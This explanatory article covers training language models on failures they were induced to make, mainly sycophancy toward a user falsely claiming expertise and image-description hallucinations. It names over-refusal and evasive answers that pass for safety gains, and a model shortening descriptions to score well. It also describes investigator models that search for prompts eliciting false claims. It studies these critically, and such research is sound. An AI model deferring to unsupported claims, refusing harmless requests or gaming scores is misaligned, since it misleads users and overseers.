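# Does training a model on its own induced failures fix the behaviour or only the cases induced?

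## Training a model on failures it was induced to make

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, often correct an unwanted behaviour by deliberately provoking it. The procedure that provokes it is called an inducer, and could be a misleading prompt, an altered image, an instruction to insert an error, or a search by a second model. The unwanted outputs that result are called induced, or self-elicited, failures. Developers pair these failures with better answers and adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it is more likely to give the better answers. The method takes little effort because the model produces the mistakes itself. It is harder to know what the training has changed, because the developer has trained the model on one kind of situation and users will put it in many others.

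### An expert who is wrong

Suppose a user asks how many bones an adult human hand has, and the model correctly answers 27. The user replies that they are a hand surgeon and that the number is 29. The model apologises and agrees, although the user has offered no evidence beyond claiming to be an expert. Researchers call this kind of deference sycophancy.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, used almost exactly this inducer: "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) lists similar wordings, in which the user says they believe the wrong answer, are 100% sure of it, have worked in the field for years, or have colleagues who agree on it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested recent models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5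 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found that a user's unsupported claim still moves them off answers they would otherwise get right.

It isn't clear how much a user's claim of expertise contributes to sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a false belief 63.7% of the time on average when the user simply stated it as an opinion, and changing the user's stated level from beginner to advanced shifted the rate by at most 4.4 points in any model. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), by contrast, reports that appeals to authority raised sycophancy whether or not the model's first answer was correct. So a developer who trains on the surgeon example may not know whether the claim of expertise or just the presence of a contrary opinion caused the failure.

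### The loop

The developer asks the model each of a few thousand factual questions twice, once plainly and once with the surgeon's claim attached. The useful cases are those where the model answers correctly when asked plainly but gives the surgeon's answer when the claim is attached. Each becomes a preference pair, meaning two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The prompt is the conversation containing the false claim, the chosen answer is 27 and the rejected answer is 29. The developer trains on the pairs, then tests the model the same way on fresh questions and counts how often it still adopts the false claim.

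In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a model on pairs of its own answers. The chosen answer was the model's response to a clean question, and the rejected answer was its response to the same question with a user's wrong preference added. These pairs train the model to give the answer it already gives to the clean question even when the user's wrong preference is present.

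The second measurement matters because training can make the behaviour worse. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on such pairs, the share of test questions on which it resisted the user's wrong suggestion rose from 48.9% to 72.0%. For the much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, that share fell from 86.0% to 73.0%.

### The DPO loss

The usual way to train on preference pairs, and the one behind those figures, is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a shortcut. Before it, developers commonly fitted a separate reward model, which scores answers, to people's comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. DPO dispenses with the separate scorer. It works from a log-ratio, which records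 how far training has moved the model towards an answer or away from it:

$$h_\theta(x,y)=\log\left[\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\right]$$

Training then minimises a loss built from the log-ratios of the two answers in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

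The prompt is $x$, the chosen answer is $y_w$ (w for "winning"), and the rejected answer is $y_l$ (l for "losing"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and the loss is averaged over all $|\mathcal{D}|$ of them. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss penalises drift from the reference model.

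The formula comes from two assumptions. One is that the probability of a person preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ equals $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ for some reward function $r$; this is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. The other is the old objective itself, high reward with a penalty on drift. Its best solution satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

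where $\pi_r$ is the optimal model for that reward and $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant. Nobody can easily compute $Z(x)$, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the loss.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall without "27" becoming more likely. For illustration, suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and that after the surgeon's claim the reference model gives "27" a probability of 0.2 and "29" a probability of 0.7. The two models are identical at the start of training, so both ratios are 1 and the loss for this pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training raises "27" to 0.6 and lowers "29" to 0.2, the loss drops to about 0.58. The loss also drops to about 0.58 if "27" stays at 0.2 and "29" falls to 0.067, but then nearly three quarters of the probability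 is on other replies, such as a remark that authorities differ. The loss is also averaged only over the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so it contains no term for what happens when the user is not a surgeon.

### Hard negatives

Computer vision used a similar loop earlier. A program that finds faces in photographs must reject nearly every region it examines. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, put the imbalance in some object detectors at 100,000 background examples for every object. Most of that background is easy to reject and teaches the detector little. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, Sung and Poggio therefore ran a partly trained face detector in the mid-1990s, added the background patches that set off false alarms to the training set, and trained it again. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection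 in Visual Scenes*, also trained a neural network on its own false detections, and Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part-Based Models*, wrote of "data-mining hard negative examples". Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) applied the idea to face recognition in *FaceNet*. They trained a network on triplets, each made up of a photograph (the anchor), another of the same person (the positive) and one of somebody else (the negative). Once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is by a set margin, the triplet's loss is zero, so the network learns only from triplets it still gets wrong or nearly wrong.

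A hard negative is a wrong example that the model currently has difficulty telling from a right one. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) say that a good one must truly belong to a different class from the anchor and that the current model must place it close to the anchor. The surgeon's "29" meets analogous conditions, because it is wrong and the model rated it highly enough to say it. In the preference pair, the prompt corresponds to the anchor, "27" to the positive and "29" to the negative. However, Sung and Poggio's detector raised its false alarms on background that was already there, whereas the developer put the surgeon into the conversation, so which failures appear in training depends on the inducer as well as on the model.

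### What a narrow or a broad fix would look like

A narrow fix lowers failures only under the inducers used in training, while a broad fix also lowers them under held-out inducers and on ordinary inputs. A held-out inducer is one the developer uses only for testing, never to make training data or choose between methods. Ordinary inputs are those nobody designed to induce failures, and the model's failure rate on them is its natural failure rate. Both kinds of fix are defined by measured failure rates, so developers can agree on which kind they have even if they disagree about what changed inside the model.

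For the surgeon example, a successful round of training could turn out in four ways:

1. Failures fall only under the trained inducer. The model holds to 27 against any number of surgeons, and gives way when a user reports that all their colleagues say 29.
2. Failures also fall under other inducers. Colleagues and textbooks no longer move the model, but its natural failure rate stays where it was. This can happen because test prompts tend to resemble one another: they are short, and they name the wrong answer outright. A student who builds a mistaken figure into a long question about something else is doing neither.
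3. Failures also fall on ordinary inputs. The student gets a correction as well.
4. Failures fall because the model has become evasive or less useful. It tells the surgeon that counts vary, or repeats its first answer whatever anyone shows it, or declines to discuss anatomy. Declining harmless requests, known as over-refusal, can pass for improved safety.

Only the third is a broad fix by the definition above. A model can reach the fourth while its failure rates fall on every test in the first three, so detecting it takes a separate test in which the user is right and the model should change its mind.

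Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They built DPO pairs from four open models' own behaviour under user pressure and trained each model to keep its correct answers. On fresh questions, they then measured how often each model abandoned a right answer under pressure and how often it corrected a wrong one when shown real evidence. With Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, abandonment fell by 32.9 points, but correction also fell, by 48.9 to 53.7 points depending on whether the evidence came as a reference note or as the user's own view. The model had become less likely to change its answers in general. On questions about obscure people and works, the same model gave way 41.9 points less often under pressure and corrected wrong answers slightly more often when shown evidence, so the training doesn't always impair correction.

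Other training methods can produce it too. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports on models given ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy, without rejected answers. When a user tentatively offered the correct answer to a question these models had got wrong, they accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time.

A low sycophancy score is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Shapira and colleagues tested models on a set where half of the user's suggested answers were correct. Claude Opus 5 accepted the suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. But Opus 5 also accepted suggestions from a trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, so its lower score is not enough to call it the better model.

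### Why the fix might be broad, and why it might not

One reason for hope is that different inducers may expose the same cause. If the surgeon, the colleagues and the confident student all succeed because the model is too strongly influenced by any assertion in its prompt, then training against the surgeon could reduce that influence and also help with the other two. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update made for one conversation will change its behaviour in some others.

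Shapira and colleagues found evidence, at least in small models, that different cases of giving in to users share a cause. They gathered 512 cases in which a model had given in to a user, used these to pick out 1,000 weights from billions, and set those weights to zero. The models then gave in less often on new questions, on a dataset not used for the selection, and under kinds of pressure absent from the 512 cases, such as users who gave a rationale or appealed to their own wishes. Scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable outside sources, with no user opinions, about a third of the same weights came up again. The altered models also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works, including corrections that were right. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism causes excessive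 praise for a user's work, which people also call sycophancy.

One reason to doubt that this training fixes the behaviour is that DPO rewards any change that makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones on the prompts supplied. The model could give less weight to unsupported assertions, ignore people who say they are surgeons, or never change an answer. These changes can all fit the training pairs equally well, so a developer who sees only the pairs cannot tell which one the model learned. If the failures also divide into several failure modes, groups that share a cause or a kind of situation, one inducer will usually reach only some of them.

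Kumar and Chopra found such a division with the expert-user inducer itself. They compared a user who claims to be an expert with a note attributing the same wrong answer to a "verified source". For each cue, they averaged the change it causes in the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. This average gives a direction that researchers can subtract from the activations. In three open models, subtracting the source direction cut compliance with the false source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while subtracting the expert-user direction cut it by at most 11. A model that no longer defers to self-declared experts in the chat could therefore still defer to a web page that calls itself verified. In one of the three, GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the source direction made the model slightly more compliant with the user.

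The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Kumar and Chopra's two directions point almost the same way, which they read as a large common component that encodes somebody having endorsed an answer, plus a small part specific to the speaker. In OLMo-3.1, another of the three models, removing the source direction reduced deference to the user about as much as removing the user direction did. Shapira and colleagues counted a third of the weights as common, which also leaves two thirds that are not. Both teams chose by hand what to remove, whereas DPO changes whichever weights lower the loss on its training pairs. Those weights may belong to the common part or to the part that responds to surgeons.

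## How failures are induced and turned into training pairs

How broadly a fix applies depends partly on where the training pairs come from. Developers have four common ways to induce failures. They can tell the model to write an error, alter the input so that the model errs, train a second model to make errors, or have another model search for prompts that cause errors. The examples below mostly concern hallucination, in which a model states something false or describes something that is not in a picture.

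### Telling the model to make a mistake

A developer who wants a wrong answer can ask a model for one. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this for mathematics in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, using a method called RISE. About 75% of the mistakes they examined from Qwen2-7B, a small open model, were slips inside an otherwise sensible step, such as a miscalculation or a dropped term, so they set out to reproduce those slips.

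The model attempts each problem five times. The researchers take an attempt whose final answer matches the reference answer and show the model one step from it, along with the problem and the earlier steps. They tell the model to make the step wrong by replacing, swapping or deleting something, which changes around ten tokens (words or parts of words). The original step becomes the chosen answer in a training pair, and the edited step becomes the rejected one. A filter discards pairs in which the edit changed too much text. The researchers don't check that the edited step is wrong, because almost any change to a number or symbol breaks a correct calculation. Each problem also contributes an ordinary pair made from one correct and one incorrect attempt.

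DPO has difficulty with two answers that differ by ten tokens, because its loss can fall while both become less likely. RISE therefore adds a second loss term that applies whenever the correct answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

After training, Qwen2-7B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 52.2% to 59.9%, closing about 16% of the gap to a perfect score. The 72-billion-parameter version rose from 68.8% to 69.8%, closing about 3% of its gap, and solved 4 of 30 problems from the harder AIME 2024 competition both before and after training. Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on AIME to the model failing those problems for reasons other than small slips. If they are right, the training did not fix a kind of failure that the inducer had not imitated.

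Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) extended the idea beyond mathematics in *SeaPO* by specifying the type of error, which could be a mistake of fact or calculation, a flaw in logic, or a hallucination. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and used the answer that a GPT-4 scoring model had picked as best. The model to be trained receives the question, the best answer and an error type, and rewrites the answer to include such an error. The rewrite becomes the rejected answer. The chosen answer is the original from the dataset, which the model being trained usually didn't write.

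To check the rewrites, Rao and colleagues had two larger models judge whether each rejected answer contained the named error. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, flagged logic errors in 11,249 of the dataset's original rejected answers and in 45,815 of the rewritten ones. Rao and colleagues trained mainly with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. KTO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven benchmarks from 64.3 to 70.2, and DPO on the same data raised it to 69.4.

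The paper's other comparisons make it doubtful that this gain came from the model learning from its own characteristic mistakes. Asking for a worse answer without naming an error type already raised the average to 68.5, and having a 72B model insert the errors, instead of the 7B model itself, raised it to 71.0. Training only on mistakes of fact and calculation lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, from 72.5 to 69.6. An average can also hide losses on individual tests. For example, Llama-3-8B improved from 36.2 to 55.0 on one measure of truthfulness but got worse on both mathematics tests and the reasoning test.

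Telling a model to err is a crude way to imitate how it errs by itself, and Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, tried to do better. Their method, APASI, is for models that describe pictures. Such models tend to mention objects that usually appear together, rely on the preceding text more than on the picture, and hallucinate more towards the end of a description. APASI reproduces all of this:

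1. The model describes each picture, and this description becomes the chosen answer.
2. A program counts which objects the model mentions together across all its descriptions. For a description with a plate in it, the program might pick a fork, provided that the description does not already mention one.
3. The program selects about a fifth of the sentences for replacement. The last sentence is nearly twice as likely to be selected as the first.
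4. The model receives the text up to that point, without the picture, and an opening such as "A fork appears". It completes the sentence, and the description with the new sentence becomes the rejected answer.

Nobody checks either description against the picture, so the chosen one may also contain hallucinations. The method assumes only that the rejected one contains more, but that one may be right to mention a fork that the chosen one left out. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model that many of these studies use, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.0% to 38.1% with 23,000 training examples and to 23.2% with 130,000.

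All the training failures were descriptions, so yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the picture?" test for the same kind of error in a different format. The results on these questions were mixed. On the AMBER benchmark, the F1 score rose from 74.7 to 86.1. This score combines the share of the model's "no" answers that are correct with the share of questions calling for a "no" that get one. On the POPE benchmark, where F1 is calculated from the "yes" answers instead, it fell from 85.9 to 85.6.

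### Changing the input

A developer can also change what the model sees instead of its instructions. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this by removing objects from photographs. In a photograph of a kitchen, for example, an object detector finds the sink and a program masks it, and these steps repeat until the detector finds no sink. The model then describes the masked picture ten times, and the picture joins the training set if at least five descriptions mention a sink. This threshold excludes pictures on which the model erred only once or twice by chance.

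To make the pairs, the model writes descriptions of the masked picture one sentence at a time. The researchers look for places where two of the model's continuations of the same text differ, one naming only objects that the detector can find and the other naming at least one that it cannot. The first becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected one. Because the text before them is identical, the loss compares only the sentences that differ.

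On Object HalBench, which uses ordinary photographs, HII-DPO reduced the share of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's descriptions containing a hallucinated object from 52.7% to 4.0%. SENTINEL, the earlier method from which Yang and colleagues took the idea of sentence-level pairs, reached 5.5% without their masked pictures, so much of the improvement did not require masking. The masked pictures made a much larger difference on a test that also used masking, where the original model named the missing object in 68.6% of its descriptions, the SENTINEL model in 38.8% and the HII-DPO model in 18.8%. The test pictures were new, but the researchers had made them with the same procedure as the training pictures.

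The altered input can also be a question. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that presuppose something false, such as "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" when the batter has no cap. LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered correctly 58.5% of the time when asked directly whether a plausible but absent object was in the picture, but rejected the premise only 5.9% of the time when the question presupposed the object.

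The training method HalluVL-DPO starts from computer-generated pictures. A detector identifies which objects are present and absent, and GPT-5-mini writes the questions. For a question with a false premise, the rejected answer is the model's ordinary reply, and the chosen answer is its reply after a hint that the object is absent. For a question with a true premise, the ordinary reply is the chosen answer, and a false hint produces the rejected one. The researchers keep a pair, without verifying each answer, if the embeddings of the two answers (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) are far enough apart.

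Hints also affected the length of descriptions, which the hallucination scores did not show. When Qwen2-VL-7B got a hint for only one description in each pair, the chosen descriptions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185. Training on those pairs alone shortened the model's descriptions by more than 70%. A short description names fewer objects and therefore fewer wrong ones, so the model can score well by leaving things out. To counter this, Khayatan and colleagues added pairs of equal length, some with a hint for both descriptions and some with an inserted false sentence, much as in APASI.

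After training on the full mixture, LLaVA-v1.5-7B rejected 83.5% of the false premises on the researchers' own test. On CP-Bench, a similar test, its rejection of false premises rose from 0.5% to 71.2%, but its acceptance of true premises fell from 100% to 75.5%. The untrained model scored 100% only because it accepted nearly every premise, and the average of the two figures rose from about 50% to 73%. Rejecting true premises is the same risk as with a surgeon who happens to be right, and it remained even though a third of the training pairs had true premises.

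The researchers also left out one type of pair at a time while keeping the total number constant. Scores fell mostly on tests whose questions had the same form as the missing pairs. But scores fell on every test when they left out the pairs in which a second model had changed a detail of an object that was present, such as the colour of the lights on a building. A developer might therefore get broader gains by varying what is wrong in the rejected answer as well as how the question provokes the error.

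### Training a second model to err

A developer can train a copy of the main model to be wrong, then steer the main model away from what the copy would write. *DHI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach, which produces no preference pairs and leaves the main model's weights unchanged.

The copy learns from sentences that answer a question correctly, with the position of the answer marked. Leaving out the notation for the question and the preceding text, its loss is

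$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{evil}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t)+\sum_{t\in N}(1-\alpha)\log P(y_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the length of the sentence, $N$ is the set of positions that hold the answer, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. At a position in $N$ the two terms add up to $-\alpha\log P(y_t)$. In the best run $\alpha$ was 0.05, so the copy learned to write the rest of the sentence at full strength and the answer at a twentieth of that. Guo and colleagues describe the second term as a penalty on correct tokens, but as printed the formula only reduces the reward for them. Either way, nobody tells the copy which wrong answer to give.

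When the main model writes, both models score every possible next token, and a program subtracts the copy's scores from the main model's. If the copy gives a high score to 1968 as the year of the first Moon landing, the subtraction makes 1968 less likely. The program considers only tokens that the main model already scores near the top, so the subtraction cannot cause it to choose a nonsensical one.

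Guo and colleagues designed DHI to address a problem with an earlier method, ICD, which trains its erring model on wrong answers prepared in advance. They report that models trained on specific error types mainly reproduce those types. If so, a developer who used such a model to write rejected answers for preference training would get pairs with the same narrow range of errors. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers do not count the kinds of error that either method's erring model makes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 40.1 alone, 50.5 with ICD and 53.2 with DHI. For a second test, on writing biographies, the researchers trained the erring model on biographies that ChatGPT had falsified. Because they matched these errors to the test, the result does not show that one erring model can cover many kinds of mistake.

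### Searching for prompts that cause errors

Someone has to think of each of these inducers. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find them instead. This investigator model receives a description of an unwanted response and writes a prompt intended to make a target model give it.

Training has three stages. The investigator is first trained on ordinary prompts and the target's responses to work backwards from a response to its prompt. It is then trained with DPO on pairs of prompts instead of pairs of responses, where the preferred prompt is the one that makes the wanted response more probable. This improves the success rate, but the investigator tends to settle on one strategy. To make a model state that a hand has 29 bones, it might write "repeat after me" followed by the sentence. The target complies, but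 repeating a sentence on request is not a failure that needs to be trained away.

The third stage penalises strategies that the investigator has already found. In round $i$, the reward for a prompt $x$ that aims at a response $y$ is

$$r_i(x,y)=\log p_m(y\mid x)-\lambda\log p^{(i-1)}(x\mid y)$$

Here $p_m(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the target gives the response, $p^{(i-1)}(x\mid y)$ is the average probability that the investigators from earlier rounds would write that prompt, and $\lambda > 0$ sets the size of the penalty. Once earlier investigators have learned to write "repeat after me", such prompts are probable under $p^{(i-1)}$ and earn less reward. In one experiment, the next strategies included opening with a summary or a list of topics that led naturally into the wanted text. Li and colleagues show that the procedure is a version of Frank–Wolfe optimisation, a standard method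 that improves a solution by repeatedly mixing in new components.

For hallucinations, the researchers took 3,600 targets from the incorrect answers in TruthfulQA. With 25 attempts at each, the investigators made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct support the false claim in 85.2% of cases, compared with 81.7% after the first stage alone. Pooling three rounds raised the figure to 93% but tripled the number of attempts. The gain in variety is clearer. In tests on harmful requests, the combined investigator matched the DPO-only version's 98% success rate, and its prompts were more varied, with an entropy of 2.08 instead of 0.30. However, varied prompts may not expose different failure modes, since several wordings may exploit the same weakness.

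A search also needs a reliable check, because it will find whatever the check accepts. Here the judge was the same model as the target. In one published success, the prompt is in the voice of someone who has just been bitten by a vampire, and the target continues the story with an enzyme in the vampire's saliva, which most readers would call fiction. The researchers did not retrain the target on the failures they found. To do so, a developer would still need chosen answers, which could be TruthfulQA's correct answers or the target's own replies to plain questions.

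### Keeping the inducer in the prompt or removing it

When turning a failure into a preference pair, the developer can keep the inducer in the prompt or remove it. This choice determines which behaviour the loss measures, but the papers mostly leave it implicit.

In the hand surgeon example, both versions have 27 as the chosen answer and 29 as the rejected one. The prompt includes the surgeon's claim if the inducer is kept, and is only the question about the bones if it is removed. Suppose, as before, that with the claim the reference model gives "27" a probability of 0.2 and "29" a probability of 0.7. Suppose also that without the claim the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.001.

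Both pairs start with the same loss, about 0.69, because the DPO loss depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model, not on how likely the answers were at the start. With $\beta=0.1$, reaching a loss of 0.58 means raising the ratio of the two probabilities about tenfold. If the surgeon is in the prompt, moving "27" to 0.6 and "29" to 0.2 is enough, and the model now usually gives the right answer where it used to give the wrong one. If the surgeon is not in the prompt, the probability of "27" is already close to 1, so "29" has to fall from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The loss falls by the same amount in both cases, but users who ask the question without the surgeon would not notice a difference.

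If the surgeon is removed, the pairs also don't show the model how to treat a person who claims to be an expert. Training might still reduce sycophancy a little, but only indirectly, because the weights are shared and "29" may become less likely in every context. Irpan and colleagues kept the user's wrong suggestion in the prompt. But keeping the surgeon lets the model lower the loss by learning to distrust surgeons, including those who are right.

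Removing the inducer makes more sense when the model also makes the error without it. A model that describes pictures sometimes invents forks, and APASI tries to make its rejected sentences resemble those inventions. A developer can check the resemblance by computing how probable each rejected answer is under the clean prompt. If most are as improbable as "29" is above, the training is mainly suppressing answers that the model would hardly ever have given.

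Some inducers leave little choice about whether to keep them in the training prompt. RISE and SeaPO have to drop the instruction to insert an error, since keeping it would teach the model to disobey reasonable requests, such as a teacher's request for a worked solution with a mistake for pupils to find. HII-DPO has to keep the masked picture, because the original shows a sink, which would make the rejected sentence true. Prompts found by search usually have no clean version to return to. HalluVL-DPO keeps the false premise in the question but removes the hints that shaped the answers.

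*Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes C3PO, a method for models that write out their reasoning about a picture before answering. To induce errors, the researchers masked 30% of each picture at random and, separately, told the model to rely on its expectations and partly ignore what it saw. They used the resulting reasoning and answers as rejected replies to the original picture and question, leaving out the mask and the misleading instruction, though they could reasonably have kept them. For the chosen replies, a stronger model that had the correct answer edited the model's ordinary reasoning. These pairs train the model to describe a complete picture accurately, but give it no practice at coping with a damaged picture or a misleading instruction. Some rejected replies may also contain correct guesses about the masked parts.

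Yang and colleagues also tried a third arrangement, which pairs the same answer with two different pictures. Training makes an accurate description more likely with the original picture and less likely with the masked one. When they added such pairs to SENTINEL's data, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell further, from 5.5% to 1.5%, but accuracy on VQAv2, a general test of questions about pictures, fell from 78.4% to 77.0%. Their explanation is that most of a kitchen's description is still true after the sink is masked, so the training also penalises true statements and makes the model more cautious.

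### Which errors the tests could detect

The table gives one main result for each method and shows whether its tests induced errors in a way that its training did not.

| Method | Inducer | In the training prompt? | Model | Main gain | Different way of bringing out errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, Xu and colleagues | Instruction to spoil one step of a solution | Removed | Qwen2-7B | MATH accuracy, 52.2% to 59.9% | No, ordinary mathematics problems |
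| SeaPO, Rao and colleagues | Instruction to add a named type of error | Removed | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of seven scores, 64.3 to 70.2 | Partly, through TruthfulQA |
| APASI, Lu and colleagues | False sentence written without the picture | Removed | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Descriptions with a hallucinated object, 51.0% to 38.1% | Partly, through yes/no questions |
| HII-DPO, Yang and colleagues | Object masked in the picture | Kept | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Descriptions with a hallucinated object, 52.7% to 4.0% | Partly, through HallusionBench |
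| HalluVL-DPO, Khayatan and colleagues | False premise, plus hints | Premise kept, hints removed | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | False premises rejected, 5.9% to 83.5% | Partly, through HallusionBench |
| DHI, Guo and colleagues | Second model trained to err | No preference pairs | Llama-2-7B-Chat | TruthfulQA average, 40.1 to 53.2 | Unclear, because the errors were matched to the test in at least one case |
| Investigator agents, Li and colleagues | Search by another model | No retraining | Llama-3.1-8B | Prompts found for 85.2% of false claims | Not applicable |

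Most of the tests use ordinary questions and photographs, so they help estimate the natural failure rate but provide little evidence about other inducers. TruthfulQA is closer to a held-out inducer, because its questions invite misconceptions that SeaPO did not use to make its training data. Qwen2.5-7B's score for ranking the best true answer above every false one rose from 42.4 to 60.2. But Rao and colleagues also used TruthfulQA to compare mixtures of error types. Ranking a true answer above a false one is also very similar to the preference training task, so the model's free writing may have improved less.

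Gains were small on HallusionBench, which asks yes/no questions with deliberately ambiguous, conflicting or incomplete cues. HII-DPO raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracy from 46.9% to 47.7%. HalluVL-DPO raised the model's total over three accuracy measures from 81.4 to 82.0 out of 300, or to 87.8 when training gave more weight to pairs with a clear contrast. Both methods had cut hallucinated objects in ordinary descriptions by more than three quarters. HallusionBench also requires reasoning that neither method trained, so the small gains could mean that the fixes were narrow or that many of the errors there have a different cause.

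## How hard a negative example should be

An inducer can produce a hard negative, with a subtle mistake such as a dropped minus sign in a long calculation, or an easy one that is wrong from start to finish. A developer who can get both has to decide which to train on. Researchers in contrastive learning, where a network learns by comparing similar and dissimilar examples, have found that hard negatives speed up learning but the hardest ones can ruin it. DPO treats difficulty differently from the losses they used, so only some of their results apply to it.

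### Why hard negatives help

A contrastive network turns each example into an embedding, and training moves the embeddings of similar examples together and those of dissimilar examples apart. The triplet loss in FaceNet works with squared distances:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}}=\max\big(0,\;d_{ap}^2-d_{an}^2+\alpha\big)$$

Here $d_{ap}$ and $d_{an}$ are the distances from the anchor to the positive and to the negative, and $\alpha$ is the margin, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2. Every embedding has length 1, so they all lie on a sphere. Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, point out that two random points on a sphere with many dimensions are almost always about $\sqrt{2}$ apart. A random negative therefore has a squared distance of about 2, so the loss is zero unless the positive's squared distance is above 1.8, and the network learns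 nothing from most random negatives.

Many later systems use the InfoNCE loss, which compares the positive with many negatives at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}=-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

In this formula, $s_+$ is the similarity between the anchor and the positive, $s_j$ is the similarity between the anchor and negative $j$, and the temperature $\tau$ is a positive number the developer sets. The gradient pushes each negative away from the anchor with a strength proportional to $e^{s_j/\tau}$, so the loss itself gives more weight to hard negatives, the ones most similar to the anchor.

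Suppose three negatives have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.1. Dividing each similarity by the temperature and taking the exponential gives about 8,103, 148 and 2.7. The hardest negative therefore gets 98.2% of the push, the next gets 1.8% and the easiest gets 0.03%. At a temperature of 1, the shares would be 47%, 32% and 21%. According to *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020), this emphasis on hard examples is an important reason the loss works. But *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out that a low temperature also makes training less tolerant of false negatives, which are acceptable examples treated as wrong.

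Robinson and colleagues increased the emphasis further by also changing which negatives the network sees. Their method draws a negative $x^-$ for the anchor $x$ with probability

$$q_\kappa(x^-)\propto e^{\kappa\,s(x,x^-)}\,p(x^-)$$

where $s(x,x^-)$ is the similarity of the two embeddings, $p(x^-)$ is how common the example is in the data, and $\kappa\ge 0$ sets the preference for hard examples. At $\kappa=0$ this is ordinary random sampling. In practice the researchers reweight the terms of the loss instead of drawing new samples, which takes two extra lines of code. On STL10, a set of labelled photographs, their network needed 60 passes through the data to reach the accuracy that ordinary sampling reached in 400. Final accuracy rose by 7.3 points on STL10 and by 3 points on CIFAR100, while on CIFAR10 the gain disappeared once each anchor had many negatives.

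Raising $\kappa$ helped only up to a point, and high values did harm. But when Robinson and colleagues used the true labels to find positives, accuracy kept rising with $\kappa$ until it levelled off. They suggest that false negatives caused the harm, because the examples closest to an anchor often belong to its own class. If so, even very hard negatives are useful when their labels are right.

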